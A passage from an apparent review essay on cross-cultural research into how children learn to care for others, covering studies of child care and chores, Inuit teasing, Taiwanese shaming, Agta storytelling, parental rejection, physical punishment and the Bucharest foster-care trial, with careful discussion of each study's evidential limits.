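Ember's finding about water and firewood suggests that where a child works may matter as much as the work itself. Boys who herd animals spend their days with other boys, while girls who mind babies and cook stay near the house, among women and small children. Whiting and Edwards found that children in every community behave in much the same way toward a given kind of companion. They mostly offer infants help, comfort and friendly attention. They seek help, contact and attention from adults. With other children they are sociable but also wrestle and trade insults.

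In 1988 Beatrice Whiting and Carolyn Edwards extended the comparison to 12 communities and made this their main explanation. They argued that infants bring out nurturing behavior in almost any child, and that children who are often with infants get the most practice at it. If so, a ten-year-old boy and girl may differ mainly because adults have had them spend their time with different people for years.

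But a girl who is gentle with a baby may simply be responding to the baby. Caring for infants is training only if it also changes how she behaves when no infant is there. *Children's Social Behaviors and Peer Interactions in Diverse Cultures* (Edwards, de Guzman and colleagues, 2006) reports how girls in the 12 communities behaved with other girls of about their own age. Friendly talk and greeting was the most common kind of behaviour in all but one community. The second most common was nurturance in the three communities where girls did the most child care, and aggression or dominance in the others.

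In those three communities, the girls were also more nurturing towards companions who didn't need looking after, as we would expect from training. Again, though, the evidence comes from comparing a handful of communities, and it conflicts with what Ember found among Luo boys. Perhaps boys carry the habit over less readily than girls, or Ember's sample was too small to show it, but nobody has settled this.

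Children also choose their company to some extent. Edwards and colleagues call this self-socialization, meaning that children shape their own development by picking activities and companions that suit them, and do so more as they grow older. A child who likes babies will spend time with them, and a mother with three daughters will probably hand the baby to the most patient one. Either choice would make the children who look after babies seem more nurturing, even if caring taught them nothing. This bias is less of a worry where only one older child is available, and least in Ember's study, although a Luo mother with several sons could still have picked the most willing.

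### What the codes left out

The anthropologists Arthur and Margery Wolf studied children in a Taiwanese village from 1958 to 1960, following the Six Cultures plan. For her book *"Unruly" Children* (2024), Jing Xu, who led the survey of parents in the Congo, Scotland and Seattle, read their field notes closely and also analysed them with language-processing software. The children she describes often disobeyed adults, negotiated with them and worked out right and wrong among themselves, so their behaviour doesn't seem to have been mainly the result of their mothers' training.

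Coding like that used in the Six Cultures study would miss much of this, because it records each act with only what came immediately before and after it. A record might show that a girl scolded her little brother, but not that she had been in charge of him all morning, or that he was provoking her because he enjoyed it. Xu follows one pair of siblings in detail and finds care and rivalry mixed together. An hour of minding a brother may include comforting, bossing and quarrelling, so a child's hours as a carer are a crude measure of practice in kindness.

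Xu's conclusions come from only one village and rely on notes that the Wolfs' team took more than 60 years ago. Still, if children learn how to behave largely from one another, the Whitings' theory needs some revision, because it attributes most of the influence to adults, through the tasks they assign.

### Learning to care by keeping animals

Children can look after animals as well as babies. In *Becoming a Caregiver*, Remorini (2025) describes herding families in the Calchaquí valleys of north-western Argentina, where she did fieldwork from 2013 to 2018. She and her co-workers spent about ten days at a time with a few households, followed children on their errands, and later observed more households in two-hour sessions. Girls and boys help look after goats, sheep and cows, and families organise the day around the animals. Remorini argues that children become able to take responsibility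 for others through this work. She calls the relationship "mutual raising" because the children develop as they rear the animals.

Remorini's account differs from that of Whiting and Edwards, who treat herding as work that keeps boys away from the people who would bring out their nurturance. Both could be right, because a boy might learn responsibility from goats and still get little practice at comforting a toddler. Remorini didn't compare herding children with others from the same valleys who have no animals, so she can't show that the animals make the difference. Such a comparison may soon be possible, because some children now herd less during the school year. The ranch houses are one to three hours' walk from a school, and some kindergarten children board there from Monday to Friday, while other families move closer. Researchers could follow these children and see whether they treat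 their younger siblings differently.

### Required chores and voluntary help

Most of the children in these studies had no choice about their work, and the Whitings thought this was partly why the work affected them. They also found that mothers pressed hardest for obedience in societies that assigned infant care to children. Barbara Rogoff, by contrast, emphasises children's own initiative in joining in.

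Very young children seem willing to help without pressure. In experiments, toddlers in their second year pick up things an adult has dropped, or open a cupboard for someone whose hands are full. Warneken (2015) suggests that evolution may have favoured such early helping because, in traditional societies, children's help affects how well adults can provide food. Whether children keep helping may depend on how adults respond. Rogoff told UC Santa Cruz that middle-class European American parents tend to assume two-year-olds can't help, and often try to keep them out of the way. A mother of Mexican heritage in Santa Cruz said a two-year-old's sweeping doesn't get the floor very clean, but she thought it taught the child to be part of the family.

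In 2014 Lucía Alcalá, Rogoff and colleagues compared two groups of mothers in Guadalajara, Mexico. Mothers from families with Indigenous roots said their children often took on work for the whole household without being asked. Mothers from more cosmopolitan families mostly described children tidying up after themselves, often because a parent had told them to. This fits Rogoff's view that children who join in freely from the start go on doing so. The difference could also arise because mothers who value initiative notice it more.

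Experiments provide firmer evidence that pressure can reduce willingness. In 2008 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing. In 2013 Nadia Chernyak and Tamar Kushnir reported that preschoolers who could have kept a sticker but chose to give it to a sad puppet later shared more than those who had been told to give it up. Both experiments used Western children and measured behaviour shortly afterwards, so we can't infer from them how years of compulsory work affect a Gusii girl, who gets no toy for her work and sees every other girl doing the same.

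The effects of chores on children may depend on whom the chores benefit and how often an adult has to ask. In 1996 Joan Grusec and colleagues reported that children aged nine to 14 who routinely did chores for the whole family tended to show more concern for others. They found no such link for chores children did for themselves or only when asked. This agrees with the Whitings' contrast between work a family needs and mere tidying up. It also suggests that their view may be compatible with Rogoff's, since a Nyansongo girl may have to mind the baby every day yet need no one to tell her when he is hungry. But the correlation could equally arise because considerate children need less reminding.

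A direct test would follow children from about age two, record which ones help unasked and which have chores imposed on them, and see who is more willing to help at ten. It would have to include communities where nearly every child has to work. Xu and colleagues note that Scottish families don't generally expect children to contribute to the household economy, so we could learn little from a Scottish sample alone about the kind of work the Whitings had in mind.

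## Moral lessons through stories, teasing and questions

The Whitings thought children became considerate by doing work that other people depended on. Adults also teach right and wrong more directly, in many places by making children feel alarmed, embarrassed, proud or afraid. Anthropologists have recorded some of these lessons in enough detail to show what the adult said and what the child had to work out.

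### Questions with no safe answer

Inuit adults in Arctic Canada might ask a small child with a new sibling, "Why don't you kill your baby brother?" The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who studied Inuit camps for decades, argues in *Why Don't You Kill Your Baby Brother?* (1994) that such teasing helps prepare children for life in a mostly peaceful community.

The question works because the child may well be jealous of the baby. The adult says aloud, in a playful and exaggerated voice, something the child may half wish, and leaves the child to consider what would happen. In another of these games, the mother of a child who has been hitting people invites the child to hit her. If the child does, she cries out that it hurts and asks whether the child doesn't like her.

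Briggs also recorded a mother giving her three-year-old the last piece of candy and urging her to eat it quickly without telling her sister. The girl broke it in two, ate one half and took the other to her sister. She evidently knew already that she ought to share, so the game gave her a chance to choose to share against her own interest, in front of an approving adult. The episode is better evidence of how Inuit adults test a lesson than of how children first learn it.

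Some questions concern the child's own safety. *Inuit Morality Play* (Briggs, 1998) follows a three-year-old girl, whom Briggs calls Chubby Maata, through six months in a Baffin Island camp of about 60 people in the early 1970s. Allerton recounts that neighbours and relatives asked children questions like "Will you come and live with me?" and "Shall I kill your father?", often persisting for some time. According to Briggs, adults wanted children to think hard about moral problems and learn to control themselves. They tended to drop a question once the child stopped reacting to it.

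Adults who are not supposed to scold need another way to correct a child. Inuit mothers in Iqaluit told reporters that their golden rule was never to shout at small children (Michigan Public, 2019). Briggs learned early in her career how seriously Inuit take displays of anger. She lost her temper with visiting fishermen who wanted to borrow a canoe, and the family she lived with shunned her. In a later essay, she called this her most powerful learning experience as a novice.

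Briggs thought the games taught more than gentleness. Killings occurred in many Inuit societies, perhaps all, and she argued that fear and distrust help to keep the peace. A child who hears affectionate adults propose terrible things may learn to be wary of people as well as kind to them. According to Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises her work, Inuit adults intend to teach this caution.

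Briggs describes the adults' behaviour in unusual detail, but she largely infers how the games affected Chubby Maata, since a three-year-old can't explain what she concluded from a question about killing her father. She also didn't compare Chubby Maata with Inuit children whose relatives seldom played these games.

### Teasing and shaming

Kaluli adults ask children questions too, but theirs have obvious answers. In an exchange that Ochs and Schieffelin published, a five-year-old girl kept begging for cooked vegetables after her mother thought she had had her share. The mother told her two-year-old son to ask his sister, one line at a time, "Whose is it? Is it yours? Who are you? Did you pick it?" The boy repeated the lines.

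The questions imply that the girl has no claim to the food and ought to be ashamed of asking. The boy learns how to refuse someone, and both learn that anyone in the family may do the shaming. The transcript doesn't show whether the girl begged less the next day.

Heidi Fung, a Taiwanese researcher, has studied shaming more systematically. In *Across Time and Beyond Skin*, Fung and Chen (2001) analysed 108 hours of video from the homes of seven middle-class families in Taipei, recorded when the children were between two and a half and four. They counted an "event of shame" whenever someone reproached the child for a present or past misdeed and tried to make the child feel bad by showing them in a poor light. For example, family members called the child a bandit or a crying devil, drew a finger down their own cheek in a gesture of shame, said that nobody would want to be friends with such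 a child, or threatened to go to the park without her.

There were 338 shaming events, about three an hour, with rates for individual children ranging from 1.3 to 5.2. The events lasted about a minute on average and took up only about 5% of the time. The true average for such families is probably lower than three an hour, because Fung and Chen excluded two other children in the project for being rarely shamed by their families. Parents also reasoned with misbehaving children, bargained with them, distracted them or ignored them.

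Fung and Chen think the family also draws the child in by sharing the shame, even though the words, taken literally, threaten to push the child out. When four-year-old Axin was riding his bike indoors, his mother asked him to put it away. Otherwise, she said, the head of his school would reproach her, as had happened when he didn't nap. Axin and his little brother wanted to know why their mother had got into trouble. She taught Axin that his behaviour reflected on her, but she stayed on his side by sharing the risk of blame.

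Parents also discouraged too much sensitivity. When three-year-old Wenwen left her colouring sheets on the floor, her little brother tore them up and threw them onto the balcony. Her mother scolded Wenwen, first for leaving the papers out and then for crying. In another family, a boy slapped his older sister after losing a game, and she kicked him. Both parents directed most of the shaming at her because she cried. The father explained that his son was a bandit, whereas the girl had more self-esteem, by which he meant that she was touchy. An American parent would be more likely to see self-esteem as something to protect.

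The researcher's filming probably affected what happened. In nearly half of the episodes, the family called on somebody to judge the child, and 35% of the time that person was the researcher, whom the children called Auntie. Her presence gave mothers a convenient audience for shaming a child, though it might equally have made some mothers hold back.

Fung and Chen found no significant change in these patterns between the ages of two and a half and four, so there is no sign that shaming reduced misbehaviour over those 18 months. But they studied only seven children, too few to reveal a modest trend, and parents may find as much to criticise in a four-year-old because they expect more of an older child.

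### Stories about the child and about animals

Taiwanese families also shame children by retelling what they did wrong. More than a quarter of the episodes that Fung and Chen analysed concerned a past misdeed, occasionally one from infancy. When Angu was not quite three, her aunt told the researcher, with Angu present, about spanking her for interrupting a church meeting. The aunt added that people at church had thrown Angu out of their office the week before, and that Angu had used dirty words. Angu made a funny noise and said she wouldn't do it again. Her aunt laughed, praised her for confessing and had her repeat the rule. The retelling gave Angu a chance to revisit her misbehaviour and act better this time.

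These recordings are part of a larger project led by the American psychologist Peggy Miller, who compared the Taipei families with middle-class white families in Chicago. In 1997 Miller, Fung and two colleagues reported on more than 200 stories that families told about or with two-and-a-half-year-olds. Storytelling was an ordinary part of life in both places, but the Taipei families were more likely to use it to teach moral and social rules, often by going over something the child had done wrong. The Chicago families used it mostly to entertain and to show the child in a good light.

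Both kinds of story teach a child how to think about herself. The child in Taipei hears that she makes mistakes and can correct them, and the child in Chicago hears that she is lovable and funny. But Miller's team compared only about six families in each city and studied how they talked, so the comparison can't show whether the Taipei children grew up more considerate or the Chicago children more confident.

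Stories can also teach a rule without criticising anyone present. For *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (2017), Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues asked three Agta elders for stories they usually tell children and one another. In one of the four they heard, a wild pig and a seacow love to race each other, but the seacow hurts his legs. The pig carries him to the sea, and they go on racing, the pig on the shore and the seacow in the water. The researchers also classified about 70% of 89 stories from seven forager societies as mainly about social behaviour.

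They think such stories help people cooperate by making rules common knowledge. A hunter needs to know that he should share meat, and also that the others know this rule. A story that the whole camp has heard can show him that they do.

To test whether storytelling goes with cooperation, researchers asked 297 Agta in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp. Then 290 adults each played a game in private. Each player saw photographs of up to ten campmates and received one token per photograph, which could be exchanged for about a meal's worth of rice. For each token, the player could keep the rice or give it to a particular campmate. On average, players kept 63% of the rice.

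People were more generous in camps with more good storytellers. When the average person's share of storytelling nominations was one percentage point higher, people gave away about 2.2 percentage points more of their rice, after controlling for camp size, kinship and region. The plausible range is 0.5 to 3.8 points, so the link could be large or slight. People were also about twice as likely to want to live with a skilled storyteller as with a less skilled one, and skilled storytellers had about half a child more on average.

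Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational". Friendly camps may tell more stories, and people in them may also praise one another more readily. That readiness could distort the results because the study measured storytelling by whom people named as good storytellers. In some camps everybody named at least one, while in one camp nearly two-thirds named nobody. The result held in a subset of 11 camps when the researchers controlled for how often people spent time together, which helps but doesn't rule out differences in warmth.

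The morals also depend on who is reading the stories. Smith and colleagues classify a tale about a winged ant as promoting equality. The ant snubs the other ants, fails to make friends with birds and winged insects, and comes back. The ants welcome her and declare her their queen, an ending that fits poorly with a moral of equality. Since only people aged 16 and over played the game, the research doesn't directly show what Agta children learn from these stories.

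### Fear and beating

In 2013 the German anthropologist Birgitt Röttger-Rössler and her colleagues compared the Bara, cattle herders in Madagascar, with the Minangkabau of Sumatra in Indonesia. The two peoples rely on different painful emotions to raise children. Bara parents beat children who disobey, and the children learn to fear them. Minangkabau adults mostly mock and shame children, who learn to feel *malu*, a form of shame.

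Röttger-Rössler, Scheidecker and colleagues (2015), in *Learning (by) Feeling*, use the term "socializing emotions" for emotions that direct people towards the norms of their society. They think these emotions develop in stages. At first, the child breaks a rule and an adult provokes the emotion by beating or ridiculing the child. Later, a look from the adult is enough. Eventually, the child feels afraid or ashamed at the thought of breaking the rule and holds back without being threatened. They compared the Bara with the Tao, who live on an island off Taiwan, and found that Tao adults cultivate anxiety in children.

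The labels fit differences that were obvious after long fieldwork, but the team had not counted how often adults used each method when it published the 2013 comparison. A people known for shaming children may also hit them, as some of the Taipei families did. A child who falls silent before an elder may feel fear, shame or respect, and it is hard to tell which from behaviour. Researchers who rely on the meaning of the local word for the emotion may be describing what adults want children to feel.

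It is also unclear how long the inner change lasts. In Röttger-Rössler's *The Eyes of the Others*, an Indonesian student returning from five years in Germany says he had forgotten to feel shame all the time and to see himself "only through the eyes of the others". One student's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that shame learned in childhood may persist only around people who expect it.

Comparing how these emotions guide children does not imply that the methods are equally good for them. The evidence that harsh punishment harms children is separate.

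### Naomi Quinn's four features

The American anthropologist Naomi Quinn thought such different methods have something in common. Her first version, Quinn (2003), in *Cultural Selves*, proposed three features of childrearing everywhere, based on research among Americans, Chinese, Germans, the Gusii, the Ifaluk of Micronesia and the Inuit. In 2005 she added a fourth:

1. Adults arrange children's surroundings so that they meet the same lesson constantly.
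2. Adults attach strong feelings to the lesson, by beating, frightening, shaming, teasing or praising.
3. Adults approve of good behaviour and disapprove of bad.
4. Adults prepare small children with simpler versions of lessons they will learn later.

Quinn reasons from what repetition and emotion do to the brain. Repeating a lesson strengthens the same connections between brain cells, so the child can't mistake what the lesson is. Emotion makes the lesson hard to forget and gives the child a reason to act on it, and being called good or bad adds to that motive.

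The third feature fits best. Angu's aunt disapproves of the interruption and praises the confession, and Bara beatings clearly express disapproval. The Agta stories fit less well, since the character being judged is a pig or an ant rather than the child who is listening.

The Taipei families fit Quinn's idea of constancy, since relatives returned to the same few rules in some form about three times an hour. Constancy is harder to see among the Inuit, because adults say the opposite of what they want the child to learn. Quinn could answer that the constant lesson is in how adults behave, since a child who hears an adult suggest killing the baby also sees everyone treat the baby tenderly. Nobody has published counts of how often Agta or Bara children encounter the lesson.

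The Inuit, Taipei and Bara cases clearly involve emotional arousal, but people in some of the same societies also work to keep small children calm. In *Parents, Caregivers, and Peers*, Scheidecker reports that carers in rural Madagascar try to keep children under three calm. Gusii mothers, from one of the six peoples Quinn relied on, looked away when a baby became excited. These cases don't refute Quinn if strong feelings become part of childrearing later, but they mean that her second feature can't describe childrearing at every age.

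There is little evidence here on the fourth feature, what adults do early on. The closest evidence is on the Inuit. Inuit adults handle infants with what Peaceful Societies, following Briggs, calls "benevolent aggression", such as overfeeding them or cleaning them roughly while they nurse. A baby who is used to affection mixed with roughness may be readier for the affectionate questions that adults later ask about murder.

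Three of these four cases can't independently test Quinn's idea. She relied on research on the Inuit and the Chinese when she developed it, and the Madagascar team started from her proposal. Only Smith and colleagues worked separately from it, and the Agta stories fit it least well. The first cases may also fit so well because ethnographers write down a shocking question or a beating more readily than a quiet correction. After reading a set of new case studies, Quinn conceded in *Good Ethnographies Make Good Theories* (2010) that each of her four claims needed qualifying.

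Her argument would be weaker if children in some community reliably kept a moral rule that adults did not repeat, praise or make frightening. Most BaYaka adults said they had learned to share by watching. Allerton describes the anthropologist Peggy Froerer's research in a village in central India, where adults never systematically teach children right and wrong. Children there still learn from rituals that illness can be a punishment for misdeeds. They even apply this idea to themselves, although adults say that children can't cause such illnesses.

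Quinn could still count seeing people share every day as constancy, and a ritual about illness as emotional arousal. This flexibility weakens the claim, because if both a beating and a word of praise count as emotional arousal, almost any interaction between an adult and a child will qualify. It would be easier to test whether children remember and obey rules better when a lesson has more of the four features. Researchers could do this within one village by recording how adults teach several rules and then seeing which ones the children keep when alone.

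### Whether children learn the intended lesson

Most of this evidence describes what adults do and seldom measures its effect. Briggs, Fung and Miller recorded lessons in close detail, but none of them tested whether children who got more of a method treated other people differently from similar children who got less. The Taipei recordings could only partly answer that question. One child there was shamed four times as often as another, but a child who often misbehaves gives her family more to shame her for, so she might look worse behaved even if the shaming helped.

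Children can take a different lesson from the one adults intend. At a preschool in Shanghai, teachers and parents urged children to share with everyone, hoping to counter what many Chinese people regard as a moral crisis. In *Becoming a Moral Child amidst China's Moral Crisis*, Xu found that the children instead gave things to people who might help them later. This resembled the adult custom of trading favours, which many of the same teachers and parents had mixed feelings about.

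## Treatment that harms children wherever it has been studied

Bara parents beat disobedient children and Taipei families shame theirs, and adults in both places believe this makes children good. A method can do what parents intend and still hurt the child. Researchers can check for harm by reversing the anthropologist's veto and looking for treatment that goes with worse outcomes in every society they study.

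### Children who feel rejected

The American anthropologist Ronald Rohner has been looking since about 1960 for treatment that harms children in every culture. In *Introduction to Interpersonal Acceptance-Rejection Theory (IPARTheory), Methods, Evidence, and Implications*, Rohner (2016) proposes that everyone needs affection and care from the people who matter most to them. For children, these are their main caregivers, whether or not they are their parents. He predicts that children everywhere who feel rejected will become hostile or close off their feelings, cling to people or insist that they need nobody, think badly of themselves, get upset easily and expect the world to treat them badly.

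Rohner distinguishes four ways to feel rejected. A parent can seem cold, hostile or neglectful, or a child can believe that the parent doesn't care, without any behaviour an observer could point to. He relies on what the child perceives because affection takes local forms that outsiders miss. While he was interviewing a woman in West Bengal, another woman peeled an orange for her nine-year-old daughter and took out the seeds, and the girl grew more and more excited. Rohner paid little attention until his interpreter explained that the orange was praise. Bengali mothers thought it improper to praise a child in words because it was too much like praising themselves.

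His main instrument is a questionnaire that asks children, or adults remembering childhood, how true various statements are of their mother or father. A second questionnaire asks about their own hostility, self-esteem and so on. The first lets a Bengali girl report that she feels wanted, whatever her mother does to make her feel it. But one of its statements is that the mother says nice things about the child, which the mother with the orange would not do. The questionnaire allows for local customs better than a stranger with a checklist would, but not completely.

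*Pancultural Associations Between Perceived Parental Acceptance and Psychological Adjustment* (Khaleque and Rohner, 2012) pooled 66 studies that used these questionnaires, with 19,511 people in 22 countries on five continents. In every culture studied, children and adults who felt accepted by their mothers or fathers were better adjusted. Among children, the link was stronger for fathers than for mothers, but a later meta-analysis of 33,081 people did not confirm this difference.

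The two researchers' earlier meta-analysis, from 2002, gives a better idea of the size of the link. Perceived acceptance accounted for about 26% of the variation in children's adjustment and 21% in adults', which correspond to correlations of about 0.51 and 0.46. These are roughly twice the correlation between sensitive care and secure attachment. The researchers calculated that overturning the finding for children would take 3,433 more studies with null results, so unpublished studies are unlikely to explain it.

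The bigger weakness is that the same person usually answers both questionnaires in one sitting. Someone who is miserable may remember her parents as colder than they were, and someone who tends to complain will complain on both forms. Either tendency would produce a correlation in every country, however parents behaved. Difficult children may also get less affection because they are difficult.

Diane Putnick and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in 2014 by following 1,247 families in nine countries for three years. Children who felt more rejected went on to have more behaviour problems and do worse at school, according to their parents. This is much better evidence than a single survey, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a family's worsening circumstances, caused both.

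Few of the people in these surveys live in small-scale societies. The main evidence on such societies is Rohner's 1975 analysis of ethnographies of 101 non-industrial societies, which also found that parental rejection was associated with poorer adjustment. The analysis doesn't rely on questionnaires, but an ethnographer who disliked a people could easily have described both the parents and the children as cold.

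Parents in about a quarter of those societies normally treated children in ways that fit Rohner's definition of rejection. He stresses that most of these parents were doing what their culture considered right. If he is correct, a custom can be common and respected and still be bad for children.

Rejection doesn't harm everyone equally. In a survey of 11,946 adults in ten countries, nearly 17% said one or both parents had seriously rejected them as children, and about 40% of this group were in reasonably good mental health. Rohner thinks one warm attachment figure makes this more likely, but he calls coping the least developed part of his theory.

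### Hitting children where hitting is normal

If the harm a slap does depends on how the child interprets it, slapping should do less harm where every child gets slapped. American research gave some support to this idea. In a study that began with 585 children, European American children whose parents hit them in the first five years behaved worse at school, but African American children who were hit did not. One explanation was that physical discipline was more common among African American families, so their children didn't take it as a sign of dislike.

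Lansford, Chang and colleagues (2005), in *Physical Discipline and Children's Adjustment*, tested this explanation in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. They interviewed 336 mothers, each with a child aged six to 17. Mothers said how often they spanked or slapped, grabbed or shook, or beat up their child, and how often they thought other parents did so. Children said how often parents in general did so. The researchers measured the children's aggression and anxiety with standard checklists. They expected little or no link between these problems and physical discipline where people regarded it as normal.

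The results only partly supported them. The link between physical discipline and children's aggression and anxiety was weaker where mothers or children thought such discipline was common, and strongest in the countries where mothers used it least. But in every country, children whose mothers used it more were more aggressive and more anxious. Being used to physical discipline evidently reduces the harm but does not eliminate it.

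The study was small, with about 50 families in most countries, and the mothers reported both their own hitting and, in part, their children's behaviour. Ward, Grogan‐Kaylor and colleagues (2024), in *Interactions of gender inequality and parental discipline predicting child aggression*, found something similar in 208,156 households with a child aged three or four in 63 countries. In countries with more inequality between men and women, discipline was less closely linked to aggression, but children were more aggressive overall.

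That last finding suggests a more worrying explanation for the weaker link. If nearly every child in a town gets hit, comparing those hit often with those hit slightly less often will show little, even if hitting makes all of them more aggressive. In their comparison of ethnographies, Lansford and Dodge found that societies that punished children more also fought more wars. A weak link within a society where nearly every child is hit is therefore poor evidence that hitting is safe.

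Other research is consistent with the six-country study. In *Corporal punishment and violent behavior spectrum*, Pan, Chen and Qu (2024) pooled 35 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between physical punishment and violent behaviour, which was stronger for more severe punishment. *Physical punishment of children*, a BMJ editorial by Heilmann, Holland and colleagues (2026), cites a meta-analysis of 189 studies from 92 low- and middle-income countries that linked physical punishment to worse health, worse schoolwork and more behaviour problems in every region. According to ScienceBlog's *Global Study Reveals Physical Punishment Harms Children’s Development Worldwide*, the meta-analysis found negative effects on 16 of 19 outcomes and positive effects on none.

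Badly behaved children may get hit more, which could explain why children who are hit behave worse. Researchers can't ethically assign parents to hit their children, so Heilmann and colleagues rely on studies that compare twins or use statistical methods to approximate an experiment. If one of two identical twins is treated more harshly and behaves worse, genes can't explain the difference. But the worse-behaved twin may have provoked the harsher treatment, so twin comparisons don't settle which caused which.

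Some researchers think physical punishment, unless severe or frequent, can help as a back-up when a child ignores gentler measures such as a time-out (a view described in *Physical discipline as a normative childhood experience in Singapore*). Most evidence is against this view, even for spanking. But the correlations between physical punishment and harm are modest, and they are least informative about rare, mild slaps, because parents who use them may differ so little from parents who never hit.

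Heilmann and colleagues also cite a comparison of 88 countries in which adolescents fought less where the law banned physical punishment. I give this little weight because countries with such bans probably differ from the rest in many other ways that affect fighting.

### Strict parents and the Bofi

Physical punishment is only one part of a parent's style. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 428 studies, Martin Pinquart and Rubina Kauser examined how parenting styles relate to school achievement, emotional problems such as anxiety, and behaviour problems such as aggression. They used Baumrind's distinction between authoritative parents, who are warm but firm and give reasons, and authoritarian parents, who demand obedience and show little warmth.

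Pinquart and Kauser found that in every region of the world, authoritative parenting was associated with at least one better outcome and authoritarian parenting with at least one worse one. They found more similarities than differences between regions and ethnic groups, and concluded that parents everywhere could be advised to be authoritative. But "at least one" is a weak standard when there are three outcomes. A region could meet it even if children of authoritarian parents there were anxious but did well at school.

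Bofi farmers coerce their children into obedience, yet Fouts found that these children turn out the opposite of how Baumrind's theory predicts. Lancy (2013), in *Babies Aren't Persons*, treats this finding as a refutation of the theory.

But by authoritarian Baumrind meant cold as well as coercive, and Lancy's summary doesn't mention how affectionate Bofi parents are. If they are strict and warm, the case counts against the idea that strictness alone harms children, and it agrees with Rohner, who would expect children to do well under firm parents if they felt loved. If they are strict and cold, the case would be a serious problem for Rohner too. To find out which is true, researchers would need a record of how parents treat their children and some measure of whether the children feel accepted. Fouts also compared Bofi children with what an American theory predicts, which can't show whether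 the Bofi children whose parents hit them most are more aggressive than their neighbours. Lansford and colleagues made that comparison.

### Children in Romanian institutions

Rohner's evidence and the research on punishment come from observing or questioning families, whereas the Bucharest Early Intervention Project was a randomized experiment that changed the care children received. It began in 2000, when Romania still kept many abandoned children in state institutions and had hardly any foster care. The American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah chose 136 children, aged about six to 31 months, from institutions in Bucharest. They randomly assigned half to foster families, whom the project recruited, paid and supported, and left the other half in the state's usual care. They also followed a group of Romanian children who had always lived with their own families.

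The institutions fed and washed the children, but staff worked in shifts and each looked after a dozen or so at a time. At four and a half, the average IQ was about 81 for children assigned to foster care, 73 for those assigned to stay, and 109 for children from ordinary families. About half of the foster children were securely attached to their carer at three and a half, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to stay. Foster care also roughly halved the rate of anxiety and depression, but it did little for attention and conduct problems.

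Many children in the second group later left the institutions too, because the researchers didn't interfere with the state's decisions. The researchers still counted each child in the group they had been randomly assigned to. This keeps the comparison fair, but it probably makes foster care look less beneficial than it was.

In early reports, children who moved to a family before about age two had higher IQs and were more often securely attached than those who moved later. This suggested a sensitive period, a stretch of early life when the brain particularly needs a certain kind of experience. By age eight, the advantage of an early move had shrunk, and on the intelligence test it showed mainly in processing speed. The benefit of moving to a family at all was also smaller but had not disappeared, and it was greatest for children who had stayed with the same foster family.

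The timing results are weaker than the main ones because the researchers randomised whether a child went to a family, not when. Children who moved at later ages, such as 28 months, were the ones who had been older when the project began. The foster group also had only 68 children, so dividing it by age leaves few on each side of any cutoff. The trial supports moving children early, but it does not establish a deadline at 24 months.

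It also can't show which part of family life made the difference. A foster child had the same adults every day, with fewer children competing for their attention. She also got more talk, more play and probably more affection. Any of these could have raised her IQ, and a different one could have made her securely attached.

### What the minimum rests on

Lancy accepts that children need a minimum of care but sets it low. He agrees with LeVine that a baby will escape lasting emotional damage if it is fed regularly while in close contact with another person, even one who pays it little attention. The Bucharest children were fed but had very little of this contact, so their losses are compatible with his view. The trial didn't test whether contact with an inattentive adult would have been enough, because the foster parents offered far more than that. Lancy relies on anthropologists who noticed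 no emotional damage among peoples such as the Gusii. Measuring the less visible problems that Rohner asks about and finding none would be stronger evidence.

Of the things every child needs, food and safety require the least argument. In the societies for which Lancy gives figures, between a fifth and a half of children died before the age of five. He also mentions that two-thirds of the 15,000 babies left at a foundling hospital in Italy between 1755 and 1773 died before their first birthday. These figures combine deaths from hunger and disease, so they don't show how much each contributed.

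The need for stable carers has the firmest experimental support, but the experiment took place in one city, Bucharest, and compared family care with a kind of institution unfamiliar to almost every society in this record. The children in the institution lacked a carer who came back every day, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a family must have two parents or that a BaYaka infant with ten regular carers is deprived.

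The claim that children need to be free of severe rejection has the widest support across countries, mostly from questionnaires. Researchers have used these questionnaires in dozens of countries, but seldom in the villages and camps where childrearing differs most from their own. For those places, the claim that children need to feel accepted is extrapolated from people who mostly live elsewhere, though Rohner's reading of the ethnographies supports it.

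Physical punishment seems to do some harm wherever researchers have studied it, but children can grow up competent despite it. *Corporal Punishment of Children in Nine Countries* reports that more than half of the children had experienced at least mild physical punishment in the previous month. Most children like them grow up able to work and raise families. A list of what harms children will therefore always be longer than a list of what they need to grow up competent.

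## Whether these childhoods produce cooperative adults

The writer Michael Erard says the lesson of Lancy's textbook is that people raise children in all sorts of ways and "they all turn out just fine". When The Sun Magazine put this to Lancy, he made the narrower claim that children grow into roles their communities accept. "Fine" could mean that children survive, can do adult work, cooperate with their own people, or treat outsiders decently, and a society can manage some of these and not others.

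### Surviving and learning the work

Before modern medicine, an average of about 27% of infants across cultures died before their first birthday, and 47% of children died before puberty (Quillette, 2018). In *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, Volk and Atkinson (2013) found that child mortality was about as high in humans as in Old World monkeys, such as baboons, and higher than in orangutans or bonobos. So having many helpers doesn't seem to have made human babies safer than ape babies.

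Infections probably caused most of these deaths, and parents could have done little about them. But some children died because a carer had died, and others because adults decided not to raise them. Lancy told The Sun Magazine that infanticide, often of disabled or illegitimate babies, is widespread in the ethnographic record and probably more common than it appears, because people don't do it publicly. He also reports that in many villages anthropologists have studied, every child was malnourished and had parasites.

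Ethnographers meet only the adults who survived childhood. If a harsh practice killed some children and left the rest unharmed, an ethnographer who judged it by the surviving adults would think it harmless. Nobody knows how large this bias is, because ethnographers rarely recorded how the children who died had been treated.

A similar problem affects competence. Children in these societies do learn to hunt, farm and run a household, but a people whose children failed to learn these skills would not have survived long enough to be studied. The skills are also local, and a childhood that prepared the Ju/'hoansi, the !Kung people whose infants Konner studied, well for foraging prepared them less completely for the way of life that followed. In the mid-1970s they got 90–95% of their living by hunting and gathering. By the 1990s they got about 30% that way and the rest from government rations,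 wages, craft sales and pensions.

### Dividing money with a stranger

Cooperation is harder to judge by eye, so some researchers have measured it with games for real money. In 1996, Joseph Henrich, who helped coin the term WEIRD, tried one with the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, and found them much less generous than students elsewhere. A team of anthropologists and economists then took the game to other places, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results from 15 small-scale societies.

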